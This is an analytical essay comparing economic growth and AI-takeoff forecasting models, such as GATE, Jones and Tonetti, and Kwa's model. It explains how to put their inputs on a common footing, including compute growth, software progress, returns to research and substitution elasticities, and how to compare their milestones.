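In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, and with wages and the cost of capital unchanged, a task that costs the same either way today will be 30% cheaper to do by machine in ten years. Acemoglu's 14.4% is the saving at one point in time, and in this model it would keep growing.

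The historical estimate depends heavily on how fast tasks were automated in the past. To measure this, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the minimum advantage of machines in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates to simulate the future under two calibrations. Part of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

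| | AI continues historical patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Industry used for calibration | All private business | Computers and electronics |
| Yearly improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial growth of income per person | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| Timing of any explosion | None for at least 75 years | Infinite income around 2060 |

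In the first calibration, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at today's rate. Growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. In the second calibration, growth explodes only if machines eventually do that last 3%. If those tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

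Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. It is approximately

Φ ≈ (growth of people's productivity + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With productivity growth of 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, Φ comes to about 1. The computer industry's automation rate of 4% gives about 2. The exact value for private business is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long transition. An automation rate of 2% would already put Φ above 1, so the cautious calibration lies close to the boundary.

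All these figures come from a preliminary version dated March 2026. Earlier that month, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quoted the paper as predicting that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable after 2100. In July, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) described the paper's fastest scenario as reaching 13% growth by 2040, up from 9.6% in the March version. Anyone comparing the model with others should record which version the numbers came from.

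### Epoch AI's GATE

GATE also has weak links, but AI can multiply as the economy invests in it. *GATE* describes a loop that repeats every simulated year:

1. A planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The aim is to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.
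2. The investment increases effective compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate of hardware or software efficiency by only about 10%. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and 30% of the stock wears out each year.
3. The planner splits effective compute between training and running AI. Training determines which tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers", each an amount of AI that does the work of one person at a task. The hardest tasks take about a billion times as much compute per digital worker as the easiest.
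4. People and digital workers perform the tasks and, together with ordinary capital, produce the output that the planner divides up the following year.

With the default settings, the last step uses the equation

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and T combines all the tasks, using the same kind of function as Jones and Tonetti. A is TFP, which GATE holds constant. AI therefore raises output only by adding labour and by encouraging investment, whereas Acemoglu's formula records the whole benefit as higher TFP. A comparison of TFP in the two models would show no gain from AI in GATE at all, so the comparison has to use total output.

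Human labour grows slowly because it depends on population, while digital workers grow with investment, as machines and buildings do. Once AI can do every task, the economy can build more of both labour and capital, and doubling them doubles output. Before that point, the tasks that still need humans limit growth, though less than in Jones and Tonetti's model, because GATE's default corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6.

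In the default simulations, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, somewhere between 50% and 70% automation. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation. They report that growth usually still accelerates greatly even with much stronger bottlenecks between tasks.

Potlogea and Ho do not believe the dates in GATE's default simulation. It has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and its planner invests far more in AI than companies actually do. Epoch AI presents GATE's output as conditional on its assumptions, and more useful for showing how the feedback works than for exact numbers. The method that finds the planner's best choices can also go wrong for some settings, so Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and check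 whether a surprising result still holds.

#### The three add-ons

GATE's developers wrote three optional additions to slow the model down.

- **R&D wedge.** AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they may invest too little in it. The planner acts as if research were less productive than it is. Potlogea and Ho set this wedge at 10.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner does not know how far automation can go. In the reported run, it starts with a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that AI will eventually do all of them.
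- **Labour frictions.** Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. In the default version, all of them move at once.

With all three switched on, the economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peaks. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

The investor uncertainty is weaker than it sounds at 40% automation, because the planner learns the truth as soon as AI automates more than 30% of tasks. Only the effects of earlier caution remain. Growth might be slower still if investors stayed unsure for longer. The labour assumption, by contrast, is harsher than anything likely to happen, because some displaced workers would surely find other work.

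### The same share in each model

We can compare GATE's growth rate at 30% automation with the results of putting 30% into the other formulas. Those results are illustrative calculations, not forecasts by Acemoglu or by Jones and Tonetti.

With 30% of tasks automated and Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, his formula gives a productivity gain of 4.3% over a decade, or about 0.4% a year. That is several times his own estimate of 0.66% over the decade, and the whole increase comes from the larger share of tasks. Rounding the saving up to 15% gives 4.5%.

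The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is less accurate for large changes, but the error is small for a change of this size. A full calculation that lets the economy adjust to the cheaper tasks gives 4.6% with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and 4.7% with GATE's. Acemoglu's formula can't reproduce GATE's growth with any cost saving. Even if AI did 30% of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 30% over ten years, or less than 3% a year.

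To see what accumulation adds, suppose that AI labour on those tasks becomes unlimited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting ceiling in AI research, and it applies equally to other work made up of complementary tasks:

maximum output = L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the human workforce and f is the automated share. The formula assumes that all workers move to the tasks AI cannot do, so it gives larger gains than Jones and Tonetti's calculation, in which nobody moves.

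| Assumptions, with 30% of tasks automated | Result |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's formula, 14.4% saving | 4.3% in total over ten years |
| Unlimited AI labour, elasticity of 0.3, workers stay where they are | 17% in total |
| Unlimited AI labour, elasticity of 0.3, workers move | 66% in total |
| Unlimited AI labour, GATE's elasticity, workers move | 147% in total, once ordinary capital has caught up |
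| GATE's default simulation | Over 20% in a single year |

Each ceiling is a gain over an economy in which people do everything. Assuming unlimited AI labour instead of a fixed saving has a large effect even when weak links are strong, and a larger one with GATE's weaker links. But if the automated share stayed at 30%, output could rise by at most 147%, and growth of 20% a year would reach that ceiling within about five years. Output in GATE can keep growing because higher output pays for more compute, which automates more tasks and raises the ceiling.

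Most of the gap therefore remains when the same share of tasks is automated in both models. The result from Acemoglu's formula rises from less than 0.1% a year to about 0.4%, while GATE's remains above 20%. In GATE, AI labour accumulates and expands the range of tasks it can do, whereas Acemoglu's formula uses fixed values, chosen by the forecaster, for the number of automated tasks and the benefit from each.

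"Automated" also means something different in each model. Acemoglu's share includes only tasks that would be profitable for firms to automate within ten years. In GATE, a task counts once AI can do it. If AI could do 30% of tasks and, as in Acemoglu's inputs, 23% of those were profitable to automate, the affected share would be 6.9% and the gain 1%.

The models also start from different levels of automation. GATE begins with 10% of tasks automated, which its developers chose so that simulated spending on compute would match actual spending. Reaching 30% therefore adds 20 percentage points, which would be worth 2.9% in Acemoglu's formula. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines already did 81% of tasks in US private business in 2023, because the model counts everything people could once have done by hand, including work that tractors and spreadsheets took over long ago. By that measure, the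 economy was 30% automated in the late 1940s. To avoid this problem, the weak-link rows in the table use 30% of present-day work.

All of these corrections make Acemoglu's gain smaller, so they widen the gap.

### Diffusion, robots and market power

Sceptics of explosive growth accept that AI labour accumulates in GATE's equations but doubt that it would in a real economy. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out three things.

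The first is diffusion, the time firms take to adopt a technology. They may have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators or find ways to check what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking will be the bottleneck, because as the cost of automation falls, the cost of human verification determines how much AI work is economically useful. In GATE, a digital worker's output needs no checking. Adding verification as a task that AI cannot do would bring back a weak link that grows with the amount of AI work, which the three add-ons do not cover.

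A more basic problem is that *GATE* assumes AI can replace people at any task without needing a body, although caring for patients or wiring a building would require robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens when some physical tasks are essential to growth. If even one of them is impossible to automate, people keep working however much compute there is. If automating them is possible but takes a great deal of compute, people may still keep working as long as compute is limited.

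Physical tasks that robots never managed would rule out unlimited growth in GATE, but not a very large rise in output. If these were 40% of tasks and AI did the other 60%, output could still rise about tenfold with GATE's elasticity and workers free to move. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity lowers that limit to less than fourfold, which would make the robotics objection much stronger.

Market power could limit the number of digital workers even where AI can do the work. A company with few competitors can earn more by selling less at a higher price, while GATE's planner expands AI whenever the benefit to consumers justifies it. GATE has no prices or wages, so users cannot test how much difference market power would make.

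GATE also omits some things that would speed up growth. Because TFP is constant, AI never accelerates research into medicines, materials or anything else apart from chips and AI software. Potlogea and Ho add that AI researchers have criticised the model for leaving out a software-driven takeoff.

Economists who include weak links in their models disagree about how much those links protect against explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead makes data the main input to AI. In its model, data improves AI at tasks it already does, extends it to new ones and does not wear out, so growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another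 2026 model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The growth forecasts depend mainly on how quickly the remaining human share shrinks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, partly because he expects automation to come earlier than they allow for. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from the past record of whole industries. GATE calculates it from the training requirement and the growth of effective compute, so changing those inputs also changes its growth forecast.

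## Putting the inputs into common units

Two models can share an input only if it means the same thing in both. Kwa enters software progress as a yearly factor, which he sets at 5. Davidson enters it as doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research spending, which he sets at about 1.25. Both numbers describe how fast algorithms improve, but Davidson's 1.25 would be meaningless in Kwa's model.

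A comparison therefore starts with four steps:

1. List every number and time series that each model needs, with its unit, its date and exactly what it counts.
2. Mark the inputs that mean the same thing in more than one model. Their names are a poor guide.
3. Convert those inputs to one unit.
4. Choose a shared central value and a range for each, using measurements where they exist.

Inputs with no counterpart in the other models stay at their developers' values.

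The third step is easy for growth rates. Growth by a factor of g a year equals log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. It also equals ln g log points a year, the unit economists prefer. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. For example, growth by a factor of 3 a year is 0.48 OOM a year, 1.10 log points a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months.

Speed-ups need more care because growth compounds. If software improves threefold a year and progress then becomes twice as fast, software makes two years' gains in one year and improves ninefold. Doubling the factor from 3 to 6 would understate the change.

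### Compute growth

Recent figures for compute growth range from 2.6 to 4.5 times a year. Kwa used 2.6 in his model for METR and 3 in a July note on coding at Anthropic (Kwa 2026). 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year. The 4.5 figure is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the largest training runs, and Tadepalli uses it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

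| What is growing | Factor a year | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in Kwa's model, until 2029 | 2.6 | 0.41 | 8.7 months |
| Compute in Kwa's July note | 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3 | 0.52 | 7 months |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 months |

Part of this spread comes from counting different things. The largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if a company gives it a bigger share of the chips or runs it for longer, but neither can increase indefinitely. At the rates in the table, after five years the largest run would need nearly five times its present share of world capacity, or would have to run for longer.

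Models also differ in whether they divide compute by use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI and for training as separate inputs, and a shortage of any of them could hold research back. Kwa uses a single quantity, which determines both how capable the best AI is and how much research the company can do. A modeller comparing Kwa with a model that separates these uses has to decide whether all of them grow at the shared rate.

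A shared value of 3x a year, with a range of 2.6x to 4.5x, covers these estimates. The choice of value matters less than the width of the range suggests. If software improves 5x a year and the training requirement is 6 OOM away, effective compute reaches it in 5.4 years at the bottom of the range and 4.4 years at the top.

### Inputs that another model calculates

Most of the models take investment in compute as an input, but in Epoch AI's GATE the planner chooses it. If a modeller fixes the investment path in GATE, higher output no longer leads to more compute, and the model is reduced to an automation curve attached to a production function.

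Imposing the shared compute path on GATE would remove much of what makes it different from Acemoglu's formula. It is better to run GATE twice, once with the shared path and once with its planner choosing the path, and to report both results. A modeller can also use the compute path from the second run in the models that need one.

The same problem affects other quantities:

| Quantity | Entered by the forecaster | Calculated inside the model |
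|---|---|---|
| Investment in compute | Cotra, Direct Approach, AI Futures Model, Kwa | GATE, and partly the Full Takeoff Model |
| Software progress after the first year | Cotra, Direct Approach | Full Takeoff Model, AI Futures Model, Kwa, GATE |
| Share of tasks automated after the first year | Acemoglu | Full Takeoff Model, AI Futures Model, Kwa, GATE, Jones and Tonetti |

Modellers can share only the starting value of a quantity in the right-hand column. Kwa's factor of 5 for software is the rate in January 2026, and his equations determine every later rate. In Cotra's model, the same factor would apply every year until software neared its ceiling. Both models would start from the same number, but their paths would separate because their structures differ.

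### Software progress

"Software progress" can mean that an AI of a given ability takes less compute to train, that it takes less compute to run, or that better algorithms let AI do something it could not do before with any amount of compute. Tadepalli gathered four measurements of the first two kinds. The last column gives his sources' 95% intervals, except in the first row, which gives a 90% interval.

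| What researchers measured | Factor a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Compute to reach a fixed performance in image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 | none |

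The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over 11 years, or about 2.2 times a year. But a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 over the whole period. A modeller who wants to know what AI research could achieve without more compute should therefore test a much lower rate than the usual 2.5 to 3 times a year, which comes from a period when compute was growing quickly.

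Falling prices are a bad substitute for these measurements. The price of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing account for part of the drop. Developers have also learned to make the finished AI cheaper to run by spending more compute on training, which shifts costs to training.

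Kwa assumes that training and running AI become more efficient at the same rate, so one number covers both. Tadepalli treats running AI more efficiently and the ability to do new tasks as separate quantities. If AI gets better at a task it could already do, he also counts that as an efficiency gain, although most people would call it a gain in capability. Kwa's figure of 5 times a year therefore has no single equivalent in Tadepalli's model.

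#### Converting the 2026 acceleration

Most of these measurements predate the acceleration at Anthropic. The main evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR compared growth in Anthropic's scores on a capability index before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

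This is a speed-up in overall capability, which depends on training compute as well as software. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, so software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress. If software used to provide a share s of the growth in effective compute, doubling that growth rate requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if software provided half of the growth, and 2.6 times with Kwa's inputs. Cotra (2026) gets a similar figure, about 2.5 to 3, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

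Suppose that software and compute each grew threefold a year before the acceleration. If compute growth stayed the same, software would have to improve 27-fold a year to double overall progress. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up would require software to improve between about 6-fold and 243-fold a year, a much wider range for a model's software input. The conversion also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same percentage gain in effective compute, which nobody has established.

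A reasonable shared value for a start date before the acceleration is 3 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7, which includes Kwa's 5. For a start date in late 2026, modellers should share METR's speed-up and its range, and convert them separately for each model.

### The share of AI research already automated

Nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research. Anthropic made its own list of 378 categories of work, weighted by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI has automated them. But it released only totals, so outsiders can't match its categories to those in a model.

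Most forecasters instead infer the share of tasks automated from uplift. In Kwa's model, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies labour by 1/(1−f), so an uplift of u implies that AI does 1 − 1/u of the tasks. His range of 25% to 50% for f in January 2026 corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

Uplift is hard to measure. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported creating about twice as much value with AI on average. The survey asked about value rather than speed because people who can work faster also take on less useful tasks, such as building a dashboard they would otherwise have done without. An experiment would be more reliable, but many developers refused to take part in METR's (2026) latest attempt because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low.

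#### From lines of code to uplift

Kwa's July note starts from an 8-fold increase in the code Anthropic's contributors produced per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The result hardly changes with other elasticities. If the elasticity is 0.5, people spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Producing 8 times as much code then requires coding to be 23 times as fast, with 17% of their time spent on it, and total output rises to 2.75 times its original level. If the elasticity is 2, people spend 83% of their time coding, so coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast, and total output rises to 2.9 times its original level.

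The estimate depends more on code quality than on the elasticity. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, as one small METR study suggests, the range falls to 1.8–2.1. Kwa also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding, and relaxing that assumption would raise the estimate. His central estimate is 2.5, which would mean that AI does 60% of the work.

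Anthropic's staff report far more. The median answer in a March 2026 survey was 4, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 from the autumn.

#### What a doubling of progress implies

Cotra checked the staff's figure against METR's finding. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally for software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour (the square of the speedup). She then raised the labour estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

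Other forecasters give very different estimates of the uplift needed for the same doubling. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that gives 3.5. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses about 5 and believes the AI Futures Model would require about 8. Anthropic has put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40, but Greenblatt is very sceptical of that estimate.

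"Uplift" can also mean two different things. Kwa's July note and Cotra both use it to mean that each researcher works faster. Kwa's expression 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated, gives the equivalent increase in the number of researchers, who get in each other's way. In the AI Futures Model, 100 times as much coding labour makes the work ten times faster. By the same square-root relationship, a 2.5-fold speed-up is equivalent to 6.25 times the staff, so the implied f rises from 60% to 84%. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would imply 99%, which Kwa's model reaches in 2032.

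These shares are too uncertain to use as a common input. Modellers should instead use the uplift as the common input, state which kind of uplift it is, and calculate the automated share from it with each model's own equations. A speed uplift of 2 to 10 times for a researcher at the leading company in autumn 2026 covers Kwa's and Cotra's estimates.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, which many papers call r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each doubling of effort makes AI more than twice as efficient. The same chips can then supply more than twice as much AI labour, and progress accelerates unless something else runs short.

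The most recent estimates are close to the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research. The 1.9 is for language models and has a range of 1.1 to 3.2. An older estimate for computer chess is 0.83. Tadepalli's own value is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

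Whether r is above or below 1 can depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. If effort also includes compute for experiments, it grows by about 1.15 log points a year, and the same software growth gives an r of 0.8.

The definition of returns matters even within a single model. In Kwa's model, returns lie between 0.8 and 3.3 for labour and compute together, but between 0.1 and 1.2 for labour alone. An estimate that measures effort only by staff still includes progress that more compute made possible, so a modeller should not enter it as the return to labour alone.

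The notation adds another trap. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard equation for the speed of progress:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, Ȧ its rate of increase, L research labour and δ a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour, L equals compute times A, so Ȧ is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

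Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while the estimates above use r for the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. Halving both parameters leaves the ratio at 2 but lowers the exponent to 1.25. Converting one into the other therefore requires knowing λ or β as well.

GATE uses yet another parameter, the percentage rise in the growth rate of efficiency for each doubling of research spending. Its value of 10% corresponds to a λ of about 0.14 but does not by itself give a value for r.

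If effort is measured in staff, a range of 0.5 to 3 with a central value of 1.2 would cover most of the evidence. A takeoff model can behave differently above and below 1, so results for the two cases should be reported separately as well as in one overall median.

### Substitution between tasks

Some models describe substitution with σ, the elasticity, and others with ρ, the exponent in the production function. The conversion is

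σ = 1/(1−ρ)

When ρ is zero, σ is 1. The more negative ρ is, the closer σ gets to zero.

The practical meaning of either number is clearest when AI labour is unlimited on the automated tasks. Two things then raise output. People move to the remaining share of tasks, 1−f, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1−f) times as much labour. The abundance of automated work also makes up for some of the scarcity elsewhere, which multiplies output by a further (1−f)^(1/ρ). Together they give the same ceiling as in the comparison of growth models, here as a multiple of starting output:

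maximum output / starting output = (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

For example, at 50% automation and a ρ of −2, the first effect is a factor of 2 and the second a factor of 1.41, so output can rise at most 2.8 times.

| Model | Tasks the parameter applies to | ρ | σ | Ceiling at 50% automation | Ceiling at 90% automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | AI research | minus infinity | 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
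| Jones and Tonetti | Whole economy | −2.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| AI Futures Model | Coding | −2 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 32 |
| GATE | Whole economy | −0.65 | 0.61 | 5.8 | about 350 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Goods and services, hardware research and software research, each separately | −0.5 | 0.67 | 8 | 1,000 |

The ceilings for Kwa's model and GATE differ by a factor of 3 at 50% automation and by a factor of 35 at 90%. So an elasticity that hardly affects a forecast for the next year or two can dominate a forecast for the end of the automation process.

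The supply of AI labour is limited in practice, which brings the models' results closer together. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and supplies 99 times as much labour as the human workforce. With the AI Futures Model's elasticity, output rises to about 31 times its starting level, which is almost at the ceiling. With GATE's elasticity, it rises to about 67 times, far below the ceiling of 350. The amount of compute available to run AI therefore matters much more when tasks substitute easily for one another.

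The ceilings also apply to different kinds of output. The AI Futures Model's ceiling of 32 applies to coding labour. Because extra coders have diminishing returns, coding gets only about 5.6 times faster at that ceiling, and experiment compute then limits how much this adds to research. GATE's ceiling of 350 applies to the output of the whole economy, before accounting for any shortage of ordinary capital. Using GATE's elasticity in the AI Futures Model would mean assuming that writing and testing code substitute for each other as easily as farming and accounting do. That assumption would need a separate argument, because converting units can't justify it.

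Kwa's model has no elasticity parameter, so adding one would mean changing the model's structure by replacing 1/(1−f) with a different expression. This may be worth trying, because Kwa's July analysis is evidence against zero substitution, at least between coding and other research work. If researchers needed the two in fixed proportions and AI helped only with coding, Anthropic's code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. That conclusion assumes researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may be writing low-value code because AI has made it easy or fun.

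The ceiling can also be used in reverse to convert uplift into a minimum share of automated tasks. If AI has the same effect as multiplying labour by 2.5, it must do at least 60% of the tasks with zero substitution, 46% with the AI Futures Model's elasticity and 30% with GATE's. Because the minimum depends on the elasticity, models given the same uplift should not also be given the same automated share.

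The models could share a central value of 0.5 for substitution between the tasks of AI research, with a range of 0 to 0.8. That range would include Kwa's assumption and nearly all of GATE's range. No direct estimate exists, and modellers have mostly borrowed their values from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the wider economy.

### Substitution between researchers and compute

In models of AI research, "substitution" can also mean how well extra thinking makes up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Kwa assumes an elasticity of 1 here. The AI Futures Model's median ρ is −0.15, or an elasticity of 0.87. These values describe a different kind of substitution from the −2 that the AI Futures Model uses between coding tasks, so a table with a single row for "substitution" would mix them up.

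Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data has 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have started using far more compute per researcher.

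Companies did so, and the basic version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that better thinking can largely replace compute.

As AI systems grow, an experiment near the scale of the best systems takes more compute, so Whitfill and Wu also ran a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

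If the elasticity is above 1, AI could drive its own progress on a fixed stock of chips, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, compute limits the research effort however much AI labour there is, so lasting acceleration would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources.

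Averaging the two results would give 1.24, a value that neither version supports. A comparison should instead run each model three times, with an elasticity near zero, near 1 and well above 1, and show the results side by side. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much compute they used for experiments each year and how large those experiments were.

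## Making the outputs comparable

Giving two models the same inputs does not make their outputs comparable if they forecast different events. Suppose that, with the same compute growth, Kwa's model forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research by 2032, and GATE forecasts that world output will be growing by more than 30% a year by 2036. The four-year gap may just be the time that automated research takes to affect the economy, in which case the models agree. Matching dates would suggest that they disagree, because AI would normally automate its own research well before the economy grew that fast.

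### The milestones and their order

The table lists the main milestones, roughly from earliest to latest. The tests for the three AI Futures milestones come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

| Milestone | Who uses it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI Futures Model | AI coders alone, on 5% of a company's compute, are as productive as its human coders would be without AI |
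| 99% of AI research automated | Kwa | People do only 1% of the tasks in AI research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Model | AI can do all AI research, with the research taste of a company whose researchers all match its best one |
| All cognitive tasks automatable | Davidson | A business could profitably hand any cognitive task to AI within a year if it made this a priority |
| AI better than top experts at nearly everything | AI Futures Model | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
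| All tasks automated | GATE | AI does every economically useful task, including physical work |
| 15% growth | Forecasting tournament | World output in one year is more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year |
| 30% growth | Potlogea and Ho | World output grows by more than 30% in a year |

Part of this order follows from the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research, including the coding, so it cannot arrive before the automated coder.

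The position of Kwa's 99% milestone is less certain. Kwa's note for METR does not separate coding from research taste, and he says he is forecasting the time to an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, without choosing between them. The automated coder comes first if AI masters coding while people still choose the experiments, but it comes after the 99% milestone if the last 1% of tasks includes some coding that is hard to automate.

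Davidson's milestone and the AI Futures Project's expert-level milestone could also come in either order. Davidson requires AI to be a profitable choice for every cognitive task, even if it only matches an ordinary worker. The AI Futures Project requires AI to match top experts, but allows it to fail at 5% of remote jobs.

The growth milestones are the hardest to place. GATE's default simulations pass 30% a year well before full automation, while growth in Jones and Tonetti's cautious calibration doesn't explode for at least 75 years. Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would bring such growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to assume that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. They still forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.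 Someone could accept every capability date in the table and still expect neither growth milestone to happen.

The delay between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it is also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. GATE has no such delay, so its date for full automation is closer to a date for full *automatability*, which should come earlier.

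### How much the definition changes the answer

Surveys show how much definitions matter, because the same people often answer questions about several milestones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, and later fed some of the forecasts into Cotra's model. Afterwards it surveyed the participants, including 78 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the median answers:

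| Event by 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or causes an equally profound transformation | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI: output more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |

Changing the definition cut the superforecasters' probability by a factor of 3.5, but the AI experts' by only a quarter. So no fixed correction can convert a forecast of AGI into a forecast of fast growth, because the conversion depends on what each forecaster believes about the economy.

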